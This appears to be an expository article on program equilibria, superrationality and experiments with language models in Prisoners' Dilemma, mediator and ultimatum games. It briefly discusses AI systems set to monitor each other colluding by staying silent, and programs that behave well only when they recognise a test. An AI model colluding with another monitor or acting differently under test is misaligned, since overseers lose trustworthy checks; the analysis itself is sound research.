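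The main practical obstacle is the number of possible proofs. Duclaux and colleagues say that completing a search through them is possible in principle but computationally impractical, so they prove what the programs do instead of running them.

FairBot also pays in to a program that always pays in, although it could keep its money and gain $200 instead of $100. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would keep its money when matched with a program that always keeps its money. To prove this about FairBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot would find no proof that its opponent pays in. Peano arithmetic can't show that without proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system for this second proof.

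Duclaux and colleagues found that when both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit, whether two PrudentBots cooperate depends on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to carry over to programs with limited searches, but the PrudentBot result is harder to extend.

### Simulating the other program

Alice's program could run Bob's program and copy the result instead of proving what it will do, but two programs that do this to each other never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε, it pays in without simulating anything. Otherwise it gives its own text to a simulation of the other program and copies what that program does.

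If ε is 0.05, each call has a 5% chance of being the last, so a chain of simulations lasts 1/0.05 = 20 calls on average, and fewer than 1% last more than 100. When both players submit this program, the last call pays in and each earlier call copies the one it ran, so both players always pay in.

Suppose Alice submits a program that pays in with probability q when it reads Bob's. Bob's program pays in with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so her average gain is

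200[ε + (1 − ε)q] − 100q = 200ε + 100(1 − 2ε)q

With ε = 0.05 this is 10 + 90q, so she gains the most, $100, by always paying in (q = 1) and only $10 by never paying in. Always paying in is also best for any other ε below one half. Making sure that the simulations end costs Bob $5 on average against a program that never pays in.

Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game. Each level of simulation resembles a round in which a player copies the other's previous move, and another round follows with probability 1 − ε.

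The method fails if Alice's program can tell a simulation from the real game, because it could then pay in when simulated and keep her money in the real game. The method can also fail with more than two players. If three programs each simulate the other two, a call starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new calls on average, so the number of calls can grow without end. If all the programs share the same random numbers, every simulation at a given depth can stop together, which prevents this growth.

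### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, which is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as covering any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions, possibly random, would produce them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest payoff that the other can force on her, again $0 in the Prisoners' Dilemma.

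In the proof, each player submits a program that checks the other program's text. If the text is right, the program carries out its player's part of a chosen outcome. Otherwise, it holds the other player's payoff to the floor. A player who submits a different program gets no more than the floor, so nobody gains by switching.

These programs can sustain lopsided deals, such as the one that gave Alice $140 and Bob $20, and also outcomes that are poor for both players. If each player pays in only 1% of the time, each gains $1 on average, and neither can do better by changing only their own program.

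An outcome that is good for both players may be bad for everyone else, as when two firms cooperate to keep prices high. Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI systems set to check one another's work. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both do better when neither reports, staying silent is cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma and defeats the purpose of the check.

### Why a causal reasoner would submit such a program

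Critch argues that FairBot poses a problem for causal decision theory. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. By the time Bob's program prints, Alice's has already found its proof, so nothing Bob's program prints can affect hers. A causal reasoner in that position would therefore print "keep". Critch replies that printing "keep" could never benefit Bob, because Alice's FairBot pays in only when the other program does. If Bob's program were the kind that printed "keep", Alice's would not have found a proof.

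But Bob makes his choice when he submits the program, not when it prints, and the text he submits causes what Alice's program reads and how it acts. A causal reasoner deciding what to submit can therefore compare programs in the usual way. The table gives Alice's gain from two programs she might submit.

| Bob's program | Alice submits FairBot | Alice submits "always keep" |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | $100 | $0 |
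| Always keep | $0 | $0 |
| Always pay in | $100 | $200 |

Alice should prefer FairBot if she thinks Bob is more likely to submit FairBot than a program that always pays in. PrudentBot would do at least as well as "always keep" in every row if it had enough power to find its proofs, since it would get $100 against FairBot and $200 against the program that always pays in. Alice doesn't need a theory about what her choice is evidence of or what else it logically determines.

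Timing matters here, as it did for the causal reasoner who could commit at noon. Alice has to choose her program before Bob's program reads it, and she must be unable to override it afterwards.

Even then, no program is best against every opponent. As Barasz and colleagues point out, someone could always submit a program that pays in when matched with any program except the one Alice chose.

### Checking the results by computer

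Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The work took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, while the researchers designed the definitions and the theorems' statements. About 96,000 lines deal with a step that earlier work had assumed, that the proof system can check its own proofs without making them too long.

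They also worked out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a problem that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a search limit. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in the programs' proof system gives another valid proof of the same length, because the system treats the two words alike and the programs never mention payoffs. The exchange also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so each program's action must be the opposite of the other's. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate, whatever the search limit. With the money machines, DupocBot would gain $200 and CupodBot would lose $100.

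In their 2022 paper, Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against every program. If it finds the proof, it defects, which makes "if I cooperate" false and the whole statement automatically true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists whatever the other program does.

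Twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. In one of them, DupocBot faces DBot, which simulates how its opponent treats a program that always defects, and then does the opposite. DupocBot defects against the program that always defects, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. But DupocBot can confirm this only by proving, within its own limit, that one of its own searches fails. If a short enough proof exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects while DBot cooperates.

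### When programs see only part of each other

Few real agents can read each other's code in full. A company might let outsiders send questions to its AI system without showing them how it works. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a signal in place of the other's code. The signal lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each.

A signal is provably useless if it reveals nothing about how a program will behave. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that produces the same signal but acts however she likes. If the players don't randomise over programs, the outcomes of the program game are then the equilibria of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoners' Dilemma both players defect. Testing has the same weakness, because a program that can recognise a test can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

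They then ran experiments with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, DBot and the programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got −1. With full transparency, everyone cooperated in some equilibria and everyone defected in others. In the only other equilibrium, both players cooperated 11/18 of the time and each got 1.5 on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DupocBot at least one ninth of the time.

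To see which equilibrium would prevail, the researchers simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs built specifically to defect against DupocBot or CupodBot, 97.5% still did.

For partial transparency, they measured how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity a signal removes:

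t = 1 − (uncertainty after the signal) / (uncertainty before it)

With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty beforehand is 3 bits, so t = 0.5 means the signal removes 1.5 bits on average. Each program also had a caution level. At a level of 0.8, it cooperated only if, given the signal, there was at least an 80% chance that it would cooperate if it knew the opponent's program. Some signals tended to mix up programs that behave alike, and others tended to mix up programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

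| Caution level | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift to cooperation was abrupt. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47, while at t = 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so greater transparency made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

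The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs are included and on the assumption that DupocBot can't find short proofs that its own searches fail. If it can, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels they also cooperate in separate bands at low transparency, so there is no single threshold. The experiments are better evidence that transparency helps programs cooperate than of how much transparency they need.

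### Language models as readers and writers of programs

A language model can read a program and predict what it will do without searching for a proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this with 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and still 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Asking models to reason step by step improved their accuracy a great deal, for example from 40.2% to 79.7% for Mistral Small.

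Suppose Alice's program reads Bob's, pays in whenever it predicts that Bob's will, and is right with probability c. Bob gains 200c − 100 dollars on average by paying in and 200(1 − c) by keeping his money, so paying in is better for him if c is above 75%. At 88%, he would gain an average of $76 by paying in and $24 by keeping his money. But the test was easier than Alice's task, because its programs were not written to fool the reader and did not depend on the reader's own code. The models also made more mistakes about programs that use random numbers.

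Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a 2025 model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model submitted programs for a ten-round Prisoners' Dilemma, after seeing each other's code from the previous stage. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive wrote more programs designed to exploit a weakness in the opponent, but gained little by doing so.

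The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage. Later programs were simpler and mostly responded to the opponent's earlier moves, as tit for tat does. Players can reciprocate over ten rounds without reading any code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models would find something like FairBot for a game played once. In a simulation of which instructions would spread, populations of honest copies and of deceptive copies were both stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, copies that simply maximised their payoff took over.

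Lin and colleagues used a language model more systematically. The model repeatedly rewrote one program in response to another, and after each attempt it received the payoffs and the results of tests for errors in the code. This method solved several small coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together.

### Mediators and contracts

Agents that can't read each other's code can leave the checking to a mediator. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a mediator might publish this rule: if both players let it decide for them, it pays in for both, and if only one does, it doesn't pay in for that player. Letting the mediator decide is never worse for Alice than keeping her money. If Bob also lets it decide, she gains $100 instead of nothing. If he decides for himself, the mediator doesn't pay in for her, so her result is the same as if she had kept her money.

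A contract can instead change the payoffs. It can work like the referee's $150 fine, except that anyone who keeps their money pays the $150 to the other player. If Bob pays in, Alice's payoffs are the same as under the fine. If he keeps his money, she gains $50 by paying in and nothing by keeping hers, since their payments to each other cancel. So she does better by paying in, whatever Bob does.

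*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to both arrangements. The researchers told each of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoners' Dilemma and three other games in which self-interest works against the group, and they proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table scales the results so that 0 is what the players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common.

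| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each one's own past play | 0.32 | not tested |
| Changing partners, with a record that also covers past partners' play | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mediator or contract, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. With one, they usually cooperated, and they mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoff. They seem to have understood that the mediator or contract had changed what was in their interest. Selection then favoured cooperation instead of reducing it.

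In theory, every arrangement can support full cooperation as an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, except the one that shows only a partner's own record. Tewolde and colleagues proved this for any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. The large differences in the first column therefore come from how well the models used each arrangement. The older GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators, partly because it often did not hand its decision to a mediator, even when a good one was available.

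The models also had to design rules that worked. In the Prisoners' Dilemma and a game about trust, 80–89% of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to hand over their decisions to the mediator. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. But a group needs only one good proposal, and in most settings at least one won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under all these arrangements, so a good mediator helps only if players expect one another to use it.

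## Cooperating on the strength of similarity alone

Suppose Alice and Bob have no mediator, no contract and no way to read each other's code. They stand at the money machines in separate rooms, and all Alice knows about Bob is that he tends to reason as she does. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that this could be enough for them to cooperate, because two equally rational people facing the same problem will reach the same answer. Alice can then rule out the cases where only one of them pays in, which leaves $100 each or nothing each. Since $100 is better, both pay in. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

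### How alike the players must be

Real people's choices don't match perfectly. Let p be the probability that Bob makes the same choice as Alice, whichever she makes. Paying in is worth 200p − 100 dollars to Alice and keeping her money is worth 200(1 − p) dollars, so evidential reasoning favours paying in when p is above 3/4. The calculation is the same for a player whose program the other side reads and predicts correctly with probability p.

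Bob's choice has to match Alice's both when she pays in and when she keeps her money. If 90% of people pay in regardless of what Alice does, Bob will probably match her if she pays in but not if she keeps her money. Suppose he pays in with probability r if she does, and with probability s if she doesn't. Paying in is worth 200r − 100 to Alice and keeping is worth 200s, so evidential reasoning favours paying in only if r − s is more than 1/2. Alice therefore needs evidence that Bob's choice varies with hers, and believing that he is generous isn't enough.

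A causal reasoner can accept all these statistics and still keep her money. Her choice can't affect what Bob does in the other room, just as it can't affect the boxes in Newcomb's problem. She therefore uses the same probability for Bob's choice whether she keeps the money or not, and keeping it comes out $100 ahead.

Similarity can still matter to a causal reasoner who chooses a program to act for her. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players submit programs that cannot read each other but receive a number showing how much they differ. Alice might submit a program that pays in if the difference is small. As with readable programs, her choice affects what Bob's program does, in this case by changing the number it receives, so she has a reason to choose a program that resembles his.

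### Players who expect others to notice

Halpern and Pass's translucent players also have a causal reason to cooperate. Alice plans to pay in, but she believes that if she changed her mind, Bob might see it in her face and change his mind too. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, worked out when this belief is strong enough. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Alice thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability β, and that if she switched to defecting he would notice with probability α and defect as well. Cooperating is worth βb − c to her and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so she should cooperate if

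αβb ≥ c

With the money machines, b is $200 and c is $100, so αβ must be at least 1/2. If Alice is 80% sure that Bob plans to pay in, she needs to think he has at least a 62.5% chance of noticing a change in her plan. The arithmetic is the same as before, since Bob pays in with probability β if she does and (1 − α)β if she doesn't, but here those probabilities differ because of what her change of mind would cause.

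In most experiments the players are strangers at computers who can't see each other's faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their expectations from everyday life into the laboratory, where those expectations arguably don't apply. If so, the condition fits several experimental patterns, such as people cooperating more in the Prisoners' Dilemma when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller. In a public goods game, each of N players has $1 and may put it in a common pot, and every dollar in the pot pays each player ρ dollars. The condition becomes αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ, which is easier to meet when the return is higher or the group is larger, and experimenters have found more cooperation in both cases. The theory also correctly predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when more firms compete on price.

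It also fits a result that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. In their Prisoners' Dilemma, 63% of people defected when they did not know what the other player had done, but 90% defected when they did. Once the other player's choice is known and fixed, that player can't respond to a change of plan. Evidential reasoning predicts the same drop in cooperation, however, because Alice's choice can't be evidence about something she already knows. A rival theory, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also predicts all the patterns in the games above. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that experimenters still need to find out whether people believe they are translucent, and how large α is.

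### Dependency equilibrium

In 2003 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a kind of equilibrium for players who treat their own choices as evidence about other people's. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), he wanted to give a rational basis for cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma. Let P(a, b) be the probability that Alice does a and Bob does b. These probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if, for every action a that Alice might take and every alternative a′,

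Σ P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

where u is Alice's payoff and the sums run over Bob's actions, and if the same holds for Bob. In a correlated equilibrium, such as the traffic light in Chicken, a player who considers disobeying keeps her expectations about the other player fixed, so P(b | a) would appear on both sides. Here she revises them.

For example, suppose the probability is 3/8 that Alice and Bob both pay in, 3/8 that both keep their money, 1/8 that only Alice pays in, and 1/8 that only Bob does. Their choices then match 3/4 of the time, so paying in and keeping the money are each worth $50 to both of them, and neither person has a reason to prefer one action over the other.

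They can also cooperate with certainty, but P(b | a′) is then undefined for any action a′ that Alice never takes. Spohn's definition handles this with a sequence of probability distributions in which every action has positive probability. In the nth distribution, both players keep their money with probability 1/n and both pay in otherwise. For every n, a player who pays in gains $100 and a player who keeps their money gains nothing. As n grows, the probability that they keep their money shrinks to zero, leaving mutual cooperation as the equilibrium.

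Mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium too. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that in games with two players and two actions each, every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. It also proves that games like the Prisoners' Dilemma have infinitely many other dependency equilibria that both players prefer to the Nash equilibrium. The definition allows so many because it hardly restricts what players may believe about an action they never take. It requires only that Alice's beliefs fit her choice, so she still needs some reason to think that Bob resembles her.

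### A compromise with distant civilisations

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies superrationality to civilisations that can never contact one another. The universe may be vast enough to contain many of them. Some may reason much as we do and care about what happens elsewhere, but want different things. If we give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

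A civilisation does not need to check what others have done, because its own choice is evidence of what those who reason similarly will choose. It also does not have to help the same civilisations that help it. In an invitation to comment on a draft of his paper, Oesterheld explains that X may have reason to help Y even if Y can do nothing for X, because X's choice is evidence that others in a similar position will help X.

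These civilisations still have to settle how much to do for one another. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem, although no bargaining takes place. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on their own goals or the other's. A unit spent on Alice's goals is always worth 1 to her. Each person's spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns, with x units worth √(2x) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 8 + 3 = 11 and he gets 2 + 2 = 4.

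Many other divisions would also leave both better off. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, giving Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. Each can work this out alone if they know the same facts and have the same solution in mind.

Treutlein proves that a compromise is Pareto optimal only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose Alice spends 4 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends none. She still gets 11, but he gets only 2.8 instead of 4, because all the spending happens where its returns have already fallen. Treutlein points out that setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities to make them equally variable can leave some parties worse off than they would be without a compromise.

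He also extends a theorem by Spohn to show that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium if the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium. Evidential reasoners could therefore all act on the bargaining solution, provided each believes that the others would do so if she did and would pursue their own goals if she did not.

The number of civilisations also matters. Suppose there are two kinds, and each civilisation can produce either 2 units of value for each kind or 3 for its own kind and none for the other. The others are equally likely to be of either kind, and everyone's choices match. With one other civilisation, compromising is worth 2 + 2 = 4 on average and selfishness is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. With ten others, compromising is worth 2 + 20 = 22 and selfishness is worth 3 + 15 = 18. As the number of others grows, the unit a civilisation gives up by compromising becomes small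 compared with what it gains from their compromising too.

A civilisation gains less from cooperating if it thinks the others probably share its values, because civilisations that want the same things have nothing to trade. In a version of the model where the value of resources grows with their square root, halving the probability of meeting a civilisation with different values cuts the gains to roughly a quarter, because each side has less reason to spend on the other and less chance of receiving anything. The gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows logarithmically.

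Even a good compromise may be unstable, because some of the parties might do better by compromising only among themselves. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution doesn't always prevent this. If those left out return to pursuing their own goals, there may be no compromise that every group of parties prefers to breaking away.

The parties' beliefs are also circular. Alice's choice depends on what she thinks distant agents will do if she compromises, and their choices depend on what they think agents like her will do. Treutlein concludes that she can't settle her beliefs before choosing. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, gave this circularity as one of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the research took place, does not currently prioritize it.

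### Knowing one's own motives

An objection called the tickle defence could undermine all of these arguments. Philosophers first used it to defend evidential decision theory against an apparent counterexample. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential reasoner apparently has to give up smoking, because smoking is evidence that she has the gene. But the gene affects her choice through a desire, the "tickle", which she can feel before she decides. Once she knows she has the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, so she may as well smoke. Ellery Eells developed this argument in the early 1980s.

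The same argument can remove a reason to cooperate. Suppose half of all people have a generous impulse, and Alice and Bob are so alike that either both have it or neither does. People with the impulse pay in 90% of the time, and people without it pay in 10% of the time. If Alice doesn't know whether she has the impulse, her choice matches Bob's with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This is above 3/4, so evidential reasoning favors paying in. But if she then learns by introspection that she has the impulse, Bob has a 90% chance of paying in whatever she does, so keeping her money is worth $180 and paying in is worth $80.

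Similarly, in Treutlein's model, every dependency equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the players' choices are independent. Superrational players whose self-knowledge removes all correlation between their choices would therefore play a Nash equilibrium, as ordinary players do.

But after noticing her impulse, Alice did a calculation and decided to keep her money. Bob reasons as she does, so he has probably noticed his own impulse and done the same calculation. Her conclusion is then evidence about his after all. If two exact copies of a program receive the same input, one copy's decision remains evidence about the other's however much is known about their motives, unless the decision itself is already known. The objection is therefore strong when people resemble each other only loosely, in their temperament or upbringing, and weak when they share the reasoning that produces the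 choice. Distant civilisations seem closer to the first case, because they would have evolved separately and might reach similar conclusions through different reasoning.

### Language models and their copies

Copies of a language model come much closer to Hofstadter's ideal than people do, though their instructions may differ and their outputs are often partly random. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models to maximise their own points in a Prisoners' Dilemma equivalent to the one with the money machines. They also told each model that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and varied X from 0 to 100.

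When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and its explanations tended to describe the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. The models' justifications mostly cited their own payoff and seldom mentioned the other player's welfare.

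A score of 80% can mean different things. In the models' most common interpretation, the other player copies their choice with that probability and defects otherwise. If the score is s, paying in is worth 200s − 100 and keeping is worth nothing, so paying in is better if s exceeds 1/2. In a few models' interpretation, the other player otherwise does the opposite, which brings back the threshold of 3/4.

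Kundu and colleagues built an equilibrium concept from the more common reading. In equilibrium, everyone uses the same strategy, and no player would gain by switching to another if each of the others had probability s of making the same switch. At s = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at s = 1 it is the strategy that is best for everyone to share. They tested the concept by increasing the benefit that a cooperator gives the other player, which lowered the predicted threshold for cooperation to 20% similarity and then to about 10%. Three of the five models they retested now cooperated almost fully once similarity reached 10–30%.

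The models were much less careful about where the score came from. When Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A company could exploit such models by attaching a high score to an agent that always defects.

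Kundu and colleagues also computed real similarity scores for five models. Scores based on how often the models agreed in tests of personality or moral judgement led to about 72% of the possible gains from cooperation, roughly what mediators achieved in *CoopEval*. Scores based on their answers to a very hard academic exam led to only about 2%, because the answers differed so much. But when the models read one another's answers and reasoning on the same exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and achieved about 62%. None of these tests directly measures whether two models will make the same choice in the game. GPT-5.4 mini had defected at every score, so a partner that cooperated because of a high score would have lost out.

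Instead of relying on a score, an agent might work out the similarity itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that include themselves in their model of the world, so that an agent's own plans inform its predictions about similar agents, which can justify cooperating with a twin. Za, Panos and Čuhel found evidence in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that language models already respond to expected correlation rather than to identity as such. Across seven frontier models, cooperation was as high with a stranger whose choices matched the model's own as with a copy whose choices also matched.

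Thinking alike is less useful when the players need to act differently. In Chicken, if Alice and Bob must use the same strategy and randomise separately, they do best by each going straight half the time. Each then gets 0.75 on average, slightly more than the 2/3 they would get in the symmetric equilibrium but half of what they would get with a traffic light.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found this weakness in practice. They told 13 models that the other player was running the same model and had them play single rounds of seven types of game without communicating. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetrical Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, GPT-5.6 Luna and most of the smaller models scored between about 0.2 and 0.65. Some small models reached 0.7–0.9 in games where players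 benefit from making the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 in games where they had to choose differently, because both copies tended to pick the same action. The two large models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better in these games. Because every model was told it was playing a copy, the experiment doesn't show how much of the models' success came from that information.

Larger groups were harder still. Sinishaw and colleagues put the smaller models in games between teams of two or three copies. When each copy had three possible actions, most of the models scored below the Nash equilibrium in nearly every game. Each copy had to guess how its teammates would divide themselves among the actions, and knowing that they all reasoned alike gave it no way to tell which copy should take which action.

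## Rewarding and penalising choices in a game that was not played

Bob's resemblance to Alice gives her a reason to pay in only if his choice varies with hers. If they might also meet in another game, where she can read his code and has something he wants, she can give him an incentive to cooperate. StrivingForLegibility worked out a case in which chance selects only one of the two games, so Alice has to reward or penalise Bob for what he would have done in the game they did not play.

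Alice and Bob each submit a program before a random draw. With probability p, the programs play the Prisoners' Dilemma with the money machines, and neither can see the other's code. Otherwise, they play an ultimatum game over $1,000, and each can read the other's code. A coin toss picks one program to propose a split, which the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both players get nothing.

Alice's program always pays in at the machines. In the ultimatum game, it works out what Bob's program would have done at the machines. If Bob's program would have paid in, Alice's offers $500 when it proposes and accepts $500 when Bob's proposes. If Bob's program would have kept the money, Alice's insists on getting $500 + d in either role. Assume for now that Bob's program accepts these terms, since some money is better than none.

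### How large the penalty must be

Alice's average payoff depends on Bob's program as follows:

Bob's would pay in: 100p + 500(1 − p)

Bob's would keep the money: −100p + (500 + d)(1 − p)

The penalty fully compensates her if these are equal, which gives

d = 200p/(1 − p)

A smaller penalty is enough to deter Bob. He averages 100p + 500(1 − p) if his program would pay in, and 200p + (500 − d)(1 − p) if it would keep the money. He gains nothing by defecting if

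d ≥ 100p/(1 − p)

Full compensation is twice as large because defecting costs Alice $200 and earns Bob $100. If p is 1/2, the two amounts are $200 and $100, the same as if they played both games one after the other. A higher p gives Bob more chances to profit from defecting and Alice fewer chances to collect, so the penalty has to be larger.

Alice is due $500 anyway, so she can add at most another $500 to her share, which leaves Bob with nothing. Full compensation is therefore possible only up to p = 5/7 (about 71%). Deterrence is possible up to p = 5/6 (about 83%), where the threat of losing his whole share only just offsets Bob's gain.

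| Chance of the Prisoners' Dilemma | Full compensation | Smallest deterrent | What Alice can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $200 | $100 | Deter and recover her loss |
| 5/7 | $500 | $250 | Deter and just recover her loss |
| 4/5 | $800 | $400 | Deter only |
| 5/6 | $1,000 | $500 | Just deter |

StrivingForLegibility also gives 5/6 as the limit, but reaches it by setting full compensation at $1,000, the whole sum available. That is impossible, because compensation comes on top of Alice's usual $500, so she would have to demand $1,500 out of $1,000. The 5/6 limit is still correct for deterrence, because the calculation doubles both the penalty Alice needs and the most she can add, and the two mistakes cancel.

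The formulas also assume that Alice's program reads Bob's correctly. If it is right with probability c, it sometimes penalises a cooperative program and spares an uncooperative one, so defecting raises Bob's expected penalty by only (2c − 1)d. When p is 1/2, a penalty of $200 deters him only if c is at least 75%, and the maximum penalty of $500 deters him only if c is at least 60%.

Bob submits his program before the draw, so even a causal reasoner in his place would write one that pays in. If Bob stood at the machine himself and knew which game he was in, his position would be much like that of the player in the counterfactual mugging.

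Alice also takes a risk. If Bob's program would keep the money and also refuses every split she will accept, she loses 100p dollars on average, though she could have avoided any loss by keeping her own money. Collateral, something Bob values that she can take without his agreement, would protect her. If p is 1/2, it would have to be worth $100 to her. The $1,000 is not collateral, because she gets a share of it only if both programs agree.

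### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

When Alice's program proposes, it can impose a $200 penalty by offering $300. If Bob's program proposes and offers the usual $500, Alice's program can enforce the penalty only by being willing to refuse. Refusing every such offer would deter Bob, but it would waste $1,000 each time. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a less wasteful rule, probabilistic rejection, under which the responder rejects unfair offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

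Suppose the sum is $100 and Alice thinks $50 each is fair, but Bob proposes to keep $60 and give her $40. If she accepts with probability 5/6, he gets 5/6 × $60 = $50 on average, the same as from a fair offer. If she accepts slightly less often, say 82% of the time, he averages $49.20 and would have done better to offer half. She averages $32.80, but would get nothing if she refused every offer below $50.

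In general, if the proposer's fair share is F and he keeps k, she accepts with a probability just below F/k. If Bob keeps $90, this probability is just under 5/9. She can lower the probability a little further for greedier offers, so he does worse the more he takes.

Other rules would also discourage unfair offers, but they lose more money to refusals. Alice could accept with a probability equal to the share Bob offers her, which is 40% for an offer of $40. Bob would then average $24, compared with $25 if he offered half. But she would also refuse half of all fair offers. Yudkowsky's rule accepts unfair offers as often as it can without making them profitable, so little is lost when the two honestly disagree about what is fair. If Bob sincerely believes that he deserves $55 and offers her $45, Alice refuses only about 9% of the time.

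However, a refusal has to be final. If Bob can try again, he can first propose to keep $90, which Alice accepts 55% of the time, and offer half whenever she refuses. He then averages 0.55 × $90 + 0.45 × $50 = $72. Alice could refuse to hear second offers, but she would miss some good deals, because people also improve their offers for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternative is worse than they thought.

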